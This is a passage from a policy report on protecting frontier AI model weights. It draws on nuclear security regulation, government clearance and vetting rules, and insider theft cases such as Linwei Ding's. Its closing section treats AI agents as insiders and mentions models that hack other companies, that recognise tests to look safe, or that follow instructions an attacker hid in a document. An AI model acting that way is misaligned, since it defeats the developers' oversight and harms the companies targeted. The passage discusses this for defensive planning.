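The test conditions favored the attacker. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had turned off the safeguards that limit hacking by public users. Those safeguards offer limited reassurance, since a thief could remove them from stolen weights. If openly downloadable models stay as close behind the best closed ones as they have been, attackers could also have similar abilities well before a three-year cycle ended, without stealing anything.

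RAND's resource estimates have the same problem. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so RAND's amateur could pay for five with a budget of $1,000. Those runs would not give an amateur the abilities of a criminal syndicate, since a real developer has defenders and the public version of the model has safeguards. But money and headcount are becoming less reliable signs of what an attacker can do. A DBT for weights should describe abilities directly, for example whether the attacker can find and exploit unknown software flaws without expert help.

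The nuclear system adapts faster than the three-year figure suggests. ONR expects operators to gather their own threat intelligence between revisions. The IAEA suggests a full review every 12 to 18 months and an immediate response to urgent threats, including extra measures prepared in advance. Even so, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in June 2026 that AI would transform hacking and defence within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). According to the same article, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws. For weights, a yearly revision would be a reasonable minimum, with an extra review whenever a test like Zero Energy shows a large jump.

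### Who could write one for weights

Developers know their own systems best, but they also pay for the defences, which can distort even a DBT that a regulator writes. The NRC strengthened its DBT after the attacks of September 2001, but GAO reported in 2006 that NRC staff had removed or weakened some proposed threats after the nuclear industry objected. GAO warned that this gave the impression that staff had considered what companies thought reasonable to defend against, as well as what terrorists might do.

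Independent researchers have less to gain from a weak DBT, and RAND's levels are a good starting point. But these researchers don't have a government's full access to secret intelligence about which states are trying to steal weights and how.

That leaves governments. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre has already published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), an assessment of threats up to 2028, and the AI Security Institute can measure what new models add to those threats. In the United States, the National Security Agency has the intelligence and is already responsible for deciding which models the June order covers. But it also hacks foreign networks, so it may be reluctant to reveal some of the methods that developers need to defend against. It would be better for the agency to supply the threat assessment and for a civilian regulator to write the DBT, take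 developers' comments and record its reasons for any change. Congress would have to create that role, since the June order does not.

The regulator could publish the level of attacker that developers must defend against and show the detailed scenarios only to inspectors and a few cleared staff at each developer. SL4 would be a sensible requirement for developers of the most capable models, because it is designed to withstand the standard operations of leading state hackers. Requiring a company to meet SL5 without government help would be hard to justify. Thiergart and colleagues, who are trying to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, say that private vetting has inherent limits and that developers may need the government's help to reach that level.

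## Setting required outcomes instead of prescribed measures

Once a regulator has decided which attackers a site must be able to stop, it can either prescribe the locks, alarms and guards or state the result it wants and leave the operator to choose and justify the means. The second approach is called outcome-focused regulation. ONR switched Britain's civil nuclear sites from prescriptive to outcome-focused security regulation in 2017. ONR (2022) said it was still the only regulator to take this approach to nuclear security.

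### Why ONR dropped its model standards

Before 2017, operators worked from the National Objectives, Requirements and Model Standards (NORMS), which specified security arrangements for sites, staff, information and transport. Lancaster University's *Independent Review of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's Security Assessment Principles* describes prescriptive regulation as essentially a checklist. A checklist is easy to inspect against, but an operator can complete it and still have a weakness that the checklist's author did not foresee.

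British safety regulators had long set goals instead of prescribing measures. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* traces this approach to the 1972 Robens report on workplace safety, which also favoured making whoever creates a risk responsible for controlling it. ONR already regulated nuclear safety this way, and the industry wanted similar flexibility in security. ONR agreed partly because operators had become much better at managing security since formal regulation began in 2003. It also wanted to make clear that the operator, which it calls the dutyholder, is responsible for the defences.

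The replacement was the Security Assessment Principles, or SyAPs. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks official estimates of what regulation costs business, reviewed the change before it took effect. RPC's *New internal guidance* (2017) accepted an estimate of £680,000 for rewriting the plans of 49 site operators and transport companies. Each plan would take about 600 hours to rewrite, half of which the company would have spent on revisions anyway. Reading the new guidance would cost another £210,000 across 299 businesses. ONR did not estimate the monetary value of the benefits, but calculated that a saving of 44 hours would cover the costs, and the businesses it consulted called this estimate conservative. The exercise measured the burden on business, so it provides no evidence on whether sites would become harder to attack.

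### Principles, outcomes and postures

SyAPs has ten fundamental principles. Five cover the conditions for good security, which are leadership, culture, human performance, suppliers and reliability. The other five cover the defences, which are physical protection, cyber security, trustworthy staff, guarding and emergency response. The 38 delivery principles beneath them are more specific. Under physical protection, for example, the operator should work out how attractive its site is to thieves, design defences to match and then look for ways through them.

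The annexes determine how strong the defences must be. They pair each category of site or information with a required outcome, numbered from 1 to 4, and an indicative security posture. The outcome is what the defences must achieve against the design basis threat (DBT). The posture describes the typical features of a system that achieves it, and an operator may use different features if it can show that they work as well. ONR withholds the annexes from the public, but the main text names three postures and uses them to grade security functions, such as detecting an intruder:

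| Grade of security function | Posture it must achieve | Required outcome it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | Fortified | 1 or 2 |
| Category B | Robust | 2 or 3 |
| Category C | Routine | 3 or 4 |

The grade then carries over to equipment. If a Category A function depends mainly on one alarm system, that system is Class 1, and the operator has to build, test and maintain it to the highest standard.

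Some rules are still prescriptive. The government sets the minimum checks on staff, and the annexes fix the clearance each role needs, so an operator cannot argue that its own vetting is just as good. Elsewhere, operators still face some pressure to choose conventional designs. ONR advises operators with a substantially different approach to discuss it early, and warns that its inspectors may need to examine the proposal in greater depth. A cautious operator might avoid this by treating the indicative posture as a checklist.

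### Writing a security plan and getting it approved

ONR's *Guide for smaller dutyholders to the application of the Security Assessment Principles* (2025) includes sample tables that show how the operator of a small site might build the security plan that ONR has to approve.

The operator first lists what an attacker might want, including nuclear material, sensitive information and computer systems. It then categorises the site by the type and quantity of material and considers whether sabotage could release radiation. These steps determine which outcome it has to achieve.

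Next, it compares each threat with each target. The sample table includes a lone terrorist, a criminal hacking gang and a lone insider, and rates the danger each poses to five targets. The insider's danger to the third target is rated moderate, and all the other combinations are rated low or very low.

The operator then designs its defences and carries out a vulnerability assessment. Its analysts may trace an attacker's steps on paper, run computer simulations, talk through a scenario or stage a mock attack. In the sample plan, the storage area must delay intruders, detect them, help staff assess alarms, control access and limit what insiders can do. The area meets all of these requirements except access control, which has a "temporary issue", so the plan refers to the Security Improvement Schedule, a list of promised improvements with deadlines. Because the schedule is part of the approved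 plan, ONR can hold the operator to those promises.

All this supports a written case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. An operator might claim that no intruder could reach the store before the guards did. It would argue that the fence alarm gives immediate warning and the doors take longer to break through than the guards take to arrive. The evidence would include timed tests of the doors and the guards. If the guards had practised only in daylight, the operator should admit the uncertainty and allow a wider margin. People who did not write the plan should review it, and the operator should protect the review from deadlines and commercial pressure. ONR also warns operators not to use a plan to justify decisions they have already made.

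ONR's inspectors then examine the case and may visit the site to check that the plan describes it accurately. They sample parts of plans rather than assessing everything, and decide how much to sample based on their confidence in the operator's leadership and planning process, the risks at the site and any recent incidents. Before approving a plan, they consider whether it achieves the required outcome and whether the operator has kept as little dangerous material as it can. An inspector of model weights could similarly ask whether any copies are unnecessary.

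The operator must keep its approved plan up to date and review it every year. It uses an ONR-approved process to grade each proposed change by how much the change could damage security if handled badly. ONR can then concentrate on the important changes.

The 2017 estimates assumed that every site would rewrite its plan within three years, but some evidently took longer. ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2024) lists the approval of a SyAPs-aligned plan at Berkeley, a former power station, among the year's achievements.

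### How inspectors judge and rate a site

After approval, inspectors mainly check whether the operator is doing what it promised in its plan. Under ONR's *Nuclear Security Inspections* (2023), they choose particular arrangements from the plan, establish what each is supposed to contribute, and see whether it works in practice. If the plan relies on backup power for the alarms, the security inspector might ask an electrical engineer at ONR how to test it.

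Inspectors often read documents before the visit and tell the operator which staff they need to see. On site, they commonly meet the company's internal regulator, a team that checks security independently of the managers who run it. They also review progress on promised improvements. They read the records of incidents the operator decided it did not have to report, which may show that it is playing down warning signs. For emergency response, inspectors can watch an exercise, judge it by their own criteria and make the operator repeat it if the result is inadequate.

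Much of the guidance for inspectors consists of questions. ONR's *Effective cyber and information risk management* (2024) asks whether the operator knows where its sensitive information is, including any that outside companies store or process, and whether the managers responsible for cyber risk also have conflicting aims such as cutting costs. It reminds inspectors to judge whether the operator achieves the outcome, regardless of the technology used. ONR's *Security Governance and Leadership* (2025) asks whether board members understand security well enough to act on what they hear, and whether senior managers support the internal regulator when it reports bad news. These questions would suit an AI developer almost unchanged, but none has a numerical pass mark.

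ONR turns the findings into a rating. Green means it will take no formal action, amber means it will seek improvement, and red means it will demand improvement. ONR also gives each site an attention level of routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced, which affects how closely it supervises the site. The level may differ between subjects such as safety and cyber security.

An inspector may also find that the operator is following its plan fully but the plan is inadequate. ONR acknowledges that this can happen, because its sampling may have missed part of the plan or the threat may have changed since approval. The inspector can then raise the matter with the operator or refer it for a fuller assessment.

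ONR's *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry, reports regulator* (2025) states that most inspections in 2024/25, across safety, security and safeguards, confirmed good compliance. But complying with an approved plan is reassuring only if the plan is good, and cyber security has been a persistent weakness. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) shows that the electricity company EDF remained under significantly enhanced attention for cyber security, and the fuel manufacturer Springfields was under enhanced attention. In November 2025 ONR assessed Sellafield, whose operator it had previously prosecuted over cyber security, against seven outcomes. It lowered the site's attention level from significantly enhanced to enhanced and set five more outcomes for the next two years. Sellafield and Springfields must both have approved plans, so approval does not rule out serious weaknesses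 in computer security, the part of the regime closest to protecting model weights.

### What the Templar review can tell us

ONR had promised the industry a review of the new approach. In July 2022 it hired Templar Executives, a security consultancy, which worked with specialists from Lancaster University. According to ONR, the reviewers had to compare nuclear security regulation in Britain and abroad, and judge whether SyAPs was effective and efficient and whether it helped operators innovate. They also had to consider whether ONR and the industry had enough skilled people to make it work, and whether the principles needed simplifying.

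The reviewers took evidence from ONR, operators and international organisations, and delivered their report in 2023. The report is confidential, and ONR's public summary gives no detailed findings or criticisms. The summary mentions "many areas of good practice" and says that the review "reflects positively" on how ONR introduced SyAPs across the industry.

This is weak evidence that outcome-focused regulation protects nuclear material better than NORMS did. The reviewers studied the principles and people's experience of them, and ONR said they were not reviewing the security of any site. Operators, who had asked for more flexibility, were a main source of evidence. ONR could also choose what to publish about a review of its own work.

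ONR then hired two companies, Global Nuclear Security Partners and Ubique Risk Management, to design security courses for executives, practitioners and specialists in the industry. ONR says in *New nuclear security training initiative to enhance industry expertise* (2025) that the courses should bring training to "a single and consistently high standard". Teaching began in May 2026, and ONR describes the courses in its annual report as part of its response to the review. ONR probably would not have commissioned a national training programme if it thought that operators, nine years after the change, already had all the skills they needed.

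### Small sites and the revisions of 2025–26

Writing an original security case is hard for a company with few security staff and little nuclear material. ONR withdrew an earlier guide for such companies pending review, and published the current version in July 2025. It is for sites whose holdings typically fall below the three main categories of nuclear material. Besides the sample tables, it includes questions under each principle that a small operator can answer to build its plan.

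ONR stresses that the guide is not a template and that following it does not guarantee approval. This keeps each operator thinking for itself, but it gives a small company less certainty than a checklist would. A start-up that had to protect model weights would probably complain about the same uncertainty.

ONR described the training courses as part of a broader programme to update SyAPs, though the July 2025 guide was still based on the 2022 edition. In 2017, inspectors had 32 assessment guides to use alongside the principles, totalling 526 pages. During 2025/26, ONR used AI to help simplify its assessment and inspection guides, cutting their word count by 36 per cent on average. Shorter guides are easier to use, but inspectors' judgements may vary more if the cuts removed detail they relied on.

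A larger reform could change how operators write their cases. In August 2025 ONR (2025) welcomed a government taskforce's interim report, which had praised Britain's goal-based approach to nuclear regulation as adaptable. The taskforce's final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), was harsher, and presented regulatory reform as a route to economic growth. Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* recounts that the final report described a sector so preoccupied with paperwork that real safety suffered, and that the Prime Minister called this a mindset of "process over outcome". The criticism is awkward because the industry's safety regulator had avoided prescriptive rules for decades so that operators would think about outcomes.

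Operators have since promised to simplify their safety cases, the documents in which they argue that a plant is safe. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) says the aim is to make them practical documents again, with new methods fully in place by mid-2027. The reform concerns safety, but security plans use the same system of claims, arguments and evidence, so they could easily become too complex as well.

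### What flexibility costs

The case for setting outcomes is strongest where technology changes quickly or sites differ greatly. A power station, a fuel factory and a partly demolished reactor need different defences, and one list of measures would probably suit none of them well. AI developers also design much of their own infrastructure and rebuild it often, so a rule requiring a particular security product could be out of date before the first round of inspections ended.

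But this approach requires the operator to have people who can think like an attacker and write a sound argument, and the inspector to be skilled enough to find any flaws in it. The main difficulty, according to Lancaster University's account of the review, is that operators find it harder to know what will satisfy the regulator, and the regulator finds their answers harder to evaluate. An AI developer would have a considerable advantage over the regulator, since it could probably pay its security engineers far more than a government could pay its inspectors.

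Two competent inspectors may also disagree about whether a case is convincing, whereas they should agree about whether a door has the specified lock. ONR uses common principles and guides to limit this variation, but the public can't tell how well they work, because the plans and the detailed findings of the Templar review are secret. Under an outcome-focused regime, a developer could more easily dispute a bad rating or talk its way into a good one.

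### Two ways to regulate weight theft

The difference is easier to see with a specific risk. Suppose a regulator wants to stop someone from copying a one-terabyte file of weights. It could write a prescriptive rule:

> The developer shall allow no more than one megabit per second on any connection out of the network that holds the weights, and shall require two authorised people to approve any copying of the weights.

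Or it could write an outcome:

> The developer shall detect and stop any attacker described in the design basis threat, including one with an administrator's password, before one per cent of the weights has left the developer's control.

A developer could obey the prescriptive rule and still lose the model. A thief using ten connections at once could send out the whole file in about nine days, instead of the three months needed with one, and would have plenty of time to do so if nobody was monitoring the traffic. The rule also does not cover an employee who walks out with the model on a storage drive. It would also get in the way of legitimate work, since a model could hardly serve millions of users through connections that slow.

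Under a required outcome, the developer could choose a faster connection if it also had faster detection. One per cent of the file is ten gigabytes, which would take a little over 13 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. A security team that could reliably detect and stop the transfer within ten minutes would meet the requirement on that route, even though the connection was a hundred times faster than the prescriptive rule allowed. Most of the developer's work would be proving that the team could do this reliably.

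| | Prescriptive rule | Required outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | A list of connections, their speed settings and records of approvals | A map of every route to the weights, attack scenarios, and timed tests of detection and response |
| What the inspector does | Measures the speed of some connections and asks one employee to try copying a file alone | Looks for missing routes, questions the assumptions and chooses some of the tests, including one at night |
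| Who can do the inspection | A technician with a checklist | A specialist who knows how skilled attackers work |
| How the developer could pass and still lose the weights | The thief uses several connections or a route the rule does not mention | The tests leave out a route, or the real attacker is better than the simulated one |

The outcome must also define the one per cent as a running total, not a limit on each transfer, because a patient thief might send a small amount each day to avoid setting off an alarm. A thief might also compress the weights first, so that each stolen gigabyte holds more of the model. The developer's evidence should cover both tactics, since a single successful ten-minute test against an obvious transfer would prove very little.

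A regulator of weights should probably combine required outcomes with some prescribed measures, as ONR does by prescribing staff vetting within a mostly outcome-focused regime. It could require a few measures that every developer of the most capable models needs, such as two-person approval for copying weights and a log of every access to them. Each developer would also have to show that its defences as a whole could stop the specified attackers. A new inspectorate with few experts should start with more prescription, because it could check fixed rules competently while it learned to judge developers' arguments. Britain's nuclear operators had similarly been under formal security regulation for 14 years before ONR introduced SyAPs.

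The regulator would also need the power to approve security plans. Regulation 22, the British rule on enrichment software that most resembles a law on weights, does not require companies to submit a plan for approval, and ONR checks them under a separate arrangement. If a law on weights did not require one either, an inspector who found a weak defence would have no approved plan to enforce. Developers change their systems too often to seek permission every time, but they could adopt the nuclear practice of grading changes in advance. A developer could then replace a broken server without approval but would need approval before opening a new route to the weights.

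## Clearing companies and vetting their staff

A developer that creates a new way to access its weights also has to decide who may use it. Under the NISP, the government first decides whether it can trust a company with classified information, then decides separately about each employee who needs to see it.

### The company's clearance

A company can't apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for work that requires access to classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company must also be organized under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of doing business lawfully. DCSA decides separately whether the company may store classified information on its own premises, so some cleared companies hold none.

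The government then reviews the company's list of key management personnel. The list includes the senior management official (SMO), who has ultimate authority over the facility, along with majority owners and anyone else who can influence the company's classified work. The SMO needs a personal clearance at the same level as the company's. So do the facility security officer, who directs security measures, and the official who runs the insider threat programme.

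The board can formally exclude other directors and executives from access by passing a resolution that they will not see classified information and are not in a position to harm the company's classified work. This would suit an AI developer, because a finance director may need to know what a model cost but doesn't need to be able to copy it. An inspector could check the resolution against the director's account permissions.

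Sponsorship would not apply to weights that a developer makes for itself, so a law would need another trigger for clearance, such as a capability threshold.

### Foreign ownership, control or influence

DCSA also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), because a company can meet all these conditions and still have an owner who answers to another government. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, even if it has never used it, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt a classified contract.

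The company completes a questionnaire, Standard Form 328, about its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. DCSA considers the answers alongside other factors, including the foreign country's record of spying on American targets and the sensitivity of the information. If the risk comes from a loan or from foreign customers, the company might repay the loan or find other customers. If it comes from ownership, DCSA usually chooses one of these arrangements:

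| Arrangement | The foreign owner's position | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Cannot appoint a director | The board certifies every year that the owner has no access to classified information |
| Security control agreement | May have a director but does not control the company | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Special security agreement | Controls the company | The owner keeps a voice on the board but not a majority, and access to the most sensitive information may need a separate government finding |
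| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Controls the company | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares and run the business independently |

All of these except the board resolution require a permanent security committee of cleared directors. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year, and the committee's chair must report any breach of the agreement, including accidental ones. DCSA can also require the company to separate its networks and email from its parent's. A contractor must notify DCSA when it starts negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer, while the government can still influence the terms.

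### Clearing an individual

Before reading a classified document, an employee needs a government decision that they are eligible, a signed non-disclosure agreement, and a need to know that particular information. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not entitle an engineer to read every Top Secret file. Employers must keep clearance requests to a minimum and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff in case they win more work.

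The applicant fills in a form about past homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Lying on it is a crime. Investigators check the answers against records and, for higher clearances, interview the applicant and people who know them. Adjudicators apply 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, money problems and the handling of protected information. They consider the whole person, so an old debt or a relative abroad does not automatically disqualify anyone. If they are still in doubt, they decide in favour of national security. A contractor's employee who is refused a clearance can see the reasons and ask for a hearing.

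Non-citizens rarely get access to classified information. DCSA may grant a non-citizen limited access if a contract urgently requires that person's unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. This access never extends to Top Secret information, intelligence or nuclear weapons data.

### Checks after the clearance

A background investigation can't detect problems that develop after it ends. Investigations used to be repeated about every five years for Top Secret clearances and every ten for Secret, so someone could fall into debt or meet a foreign recruiter years before the next one. The government now relies mainly on continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to possible problems.

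Databases miss much of what colleagues notice, so contractors must also tell DCSA about adverse information on cleared staff and suspicious attempts to get secrets out of them. They must report possible espionage to the FBI in writing. The rules forbid reports based on rumour, and courts have protected employers from defamation claims over reports that the rules require. The duty to report continues after an employee leaves, which makes it harder to escape a bad record by moving to another contractor.

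An insider threat programme combines information that different parts of a company hold separately. A manager may know that an engineer is furious about a missed promotion, while the IT department knows that the engineer has been downloading files at night. Neither fact proves anything alone, so the official in charge of the programme gathers information from personnel, security and computer records and decides whether to report it. Cleared staff also receive annual training on how foreign intelligence services recruit insiders.

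A developer could set up such a programme without any clearances. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes one at the third of its five security levels and says developers can probably start on it today. The main risk is that managers would use the programme to watch employees who criticise the company. In the NISP, staff can report security problems to government hotlines without going through their employer, and a developer's staff would need an equivalent.

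### What nuclear sites add

DOE requires people who work on nuclear explosives or have access to Category I material to join its Human Reliability Program as well as hold a clearance. Every year a supervisor reviews their behaviour, medical staff assess their physical and mental health, and security officials re-examine their files. They take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months, and undergo a counterintelligence evaluation that can include a polygraph. A supervisor who notices worrying behaviour can take someone off the work immediately, before anyone has established wrongdoing.

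Immediate removal is the part most worth copying for weights. A developer could suspend an administrator's access on suspicion without changing their pay or job title. Managers would then not hesitate to act, because they could easily reverse a mistake. The medical tests are harder to justify, because they exist partly to prevent an unwell or intoxicated person from causing a nuclear accident, and theft of weights is normally deliberate.

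Commercial nuclear power stations are a better precedent for vetting by private employers, since most of their workers have no clearance. The NRC requires the operator to check the identity, work history, credit, criminal record and psychological condition of anyone who will enter protected areas unescorted. Federal law lets the operator have the FBI check fingerprints. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for certain jobs, including control of the plant's critical computer systems. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wants the cybersecurity agency CISA to work with DCSA on similar screening for AI staff. This may require exceptions to employment law, for which he cites the NRC as a precedent.

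Nuclear operators also use the two-person rule, which limits what an insider who has passed every check can do. The IAEA's version requires both people to know the work well enough to recognise an unauthorised act, so a guard who does not understand the process cannot serve as the second person. At an AI developer, the second approver would have to read and understand the command, because approving requests without looking at them adds almost no protection.

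### How vetting has failed

Edward Snowden and Harold Martin had both passed the government's checks. Snowden was working for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii when he took secret documents and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee later said he took more than 1.5 million, though he gave journalists far fewer. He had learned his way around the agency's networks as a systems administrator, and he could copy files unrelated to his job because the computers did not enforce the need-to-know rule.

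Martin stole for much longer, taking secret material home over about 20 years while working for at least seven contractors. He was also at Booz Allen Hamilton when the FBI arrested him in 2016, three years after Snowden's disclosures. Investigators seized about 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified. That much storage could hold several frontier models. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019, though prosecutors never showed that he had passed anything to a foreign government.

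Some of the background checks were defective. USIS, a private company, carried out a large share of the government's investigations, including one of Snowden in 2011. In 2014 the Justice Department accused it of skipping the required quality review on at least 665,000 cases between 2008 and 2012, about 40 per cent of its total, to increase revenue. Its parent company gave up at least $30 million in government payments to settle the case in 2015, without a ruling on liability. The figure counts missing reviews, not people who should have failed, and a more careful investigation might not have stopped Snowden. But a company paid to clear AI staff quickly would have the same incentive to skip reviews, so an inspector should repeat a sample of its checks.

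Thorough vetting produces files that would be useful to foreign spies. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which held the government's clearance files, discovered that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of them had not applied for a clearance themselves and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers, whom American officials linked to China, also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The forms describe debts, psychological treatment and relatives abroad, all of which could help a foreign recruiter. A developer that kept similar files on the few people able to copy its weights would be creating a list of targets, so it should collect only what the checks require and delete what it no longer needs.

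These cases make vetting look worse than it is, because the public rarely hears about people whom investigators turned away or who never applied. But they do show that a developer should design its systems on the assumption that some vetted employees will steal.

### Foreign investors in AI companies

Foreign investment is common in the AI industry. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and Anthropic's include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. Under the NISP, a company might need only a board resolution if its foreign shareholder has a minority stake and no right to a board seat. That seems proportionate for weights too, since owning shares does not give an investor access to them.

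Investors can exert pressure without a board seat, however, because a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for its next data centre will listen to whoever can provide the money. The location of the weights also matters. A cleared company must be in the United States, but OpenAI has announced a large computing site in Abu Dhabi. If a developer kept weights at a site like that, the host government would control the police, the power supply and the law that applied to the staff. A FOCI questionnaire for weights should therefore cover where every copy is kept and who owns the building, as well as who the company's shareholders are.

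### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft by an insider at an AI company involved chip and data centre designs, not weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During the same period, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another.

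The indictment describes how Ding avoided notice. He pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them. Later, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office while Ding was in China. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes him pitching his start-up on stage in Beijing in November 2023. Google noticed some further uploads in early December but accepted his signed assurance that he had deleted the files. It found the main theft only at the end of the month, after learning about the pitch and searching his past activity. According to *The Moonlighter*, Google went to the FBI within days, and agents searched his home on 6 January 2024.

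A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding's lawyer had told the jury in closing arguments that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026).

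On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Even that exceeded the guideline range of zero to six months (Rosen, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología*, 2026). *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the restitution he owes at nearly $190,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to him, and Beijing objected (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

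A sentence of less than a year is a weak deterrent for someone who hopes to build a company on stolen technology, so developers cannot rely much on the courts to prevent theft. Ordinary NISP practice might have exposed Ding sooner. He would have had to report his foreign business ties, and an insider threat programme that compared badge scans with the location of his logins could have found the false scan. Google would probably have had a better chance of noticing a theft of weights as it happened, because a file of several terabytes is far larger than the two thousand pages Ding took.

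### Whether to exclude foreign nationals

Ding is a Chinese national, so the NISP's rules would almost certainly have kept him from classified work. Supporters of a similar rule for AI companies can also cite the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, which announced the indictment of three engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and other companies and sending confidential data to Iran. Their strongest argument is about pressure more than loyalty, because Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work and officials can threaten an engineer's parents. American investigators can't realistically go to China to check whether this has happened.

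Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues for vetting staff rather than requiring citizenship. It cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A citizenship rule would exclude fewer than that, because the figure includes naturalised Americans, but the loss would still be severe. Some of the excluded researchers would join competitors in China and take their knowledge with them.

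Citizenship is also a poor predictor of who will steal. Snowden and Martin were Americans, as was Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China who transferred more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company. The stolen technology included systems for detecting missile launches. The US Department of Justice announced that Gong was sentenced to 46 months.

The government briefly tried something close to exclusion in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic cut off its own foreign employees and suspended both models worldwide because it could not screen users by nationality. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

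That order covered everyone who used the models, whereas very few people need to be able to copy the weights. A developer that restricted only that small group would lose little talent. But a developer that did so on its own initiative would risk breaking US law, which generally forbids employers to reject many permanent residents and refugees over their citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Rules on arms exports suggest a better test than nationality. They allow some companies to screen foreign employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties. If investigators cannot check the relevant part of a candidate's life, the developer should give custody of the weights to someone else, regardless of the candidate's nationality.

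### Vetting without a clearance

Just Security proposes matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. For most employees, the check would cover immigration status and government watchlists. Employees who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation.

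State law can complicate staff vetting. Most leading AI developers are headquartered in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the scope of the investigation, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because candidates should not receive their own counterintelligence assessments.

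National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in early June 2026, may offer a way round this. It gave the Pentagon, DOE and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies, and the help they can offer includes personnel vetting, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Officials could keep the sensitive evidence and send the developer only a recommendation. This would improve the checks, since a private investigator cannot search intelligence files. But an engineer could lose a job over an allegation that neither the engineer nor the employer had seen. Contractors' employees can request a hearing when the government refuses them a clearance, and AI staff should have the same right whenever the government makes a recommendation about them.

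The SL5 Standard has two routes to vetting. One is a partnership with the government, which would apply its own investigation rules. The other is private and follows the standard's five sensitivity levels. Thiergart and colleagues would repeat the private checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if monitoring raised a concern or someone moved to a more sensitive job. The regular interval is much shorter than the old government cycle, but Ding's uploads lasted about a year, so they could still have started and finished between two checks at the highest level. Detecting uploads like his would depend mostly on the monitoring between checks.

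The standard lists the adequacy of private vetting among its *Open Questions*. Such vetting would probably fail to catch a recruit whose background a foreign intelligence service had carefully prepared. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar view for the know-how behind models. They expect the top two levels to need vetting to government standards, and advise companies that may want this protection to plan their personnel programmes now, because these take years to build.

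### AI agents as insiders

Developers increasingly write code and run experiments with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. An agent that manages training jobs may need permission to read and move weights. The SL5 Standard's *Threat Model* classes misaligned models, which pursue unintended aims, and compromised models, which have come under an attacker's control, as a distinct form of insider threat. Anthropic's models have already hacked other companies, in incidents that members of Congress raised with Anthropic in August 2026.

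An AI agent has no debts, relatives or travel history, so background checks do not cover it and the 13 guidelines for security clearances are useless for judging it. However, a developer can put a model through thousands of simulated opportunities to steal before giving it any access, which no employer could do with a person. Good results are less reassuring if the model can recognise a test. An agent that passed the tests honestly might still follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document it was processing.

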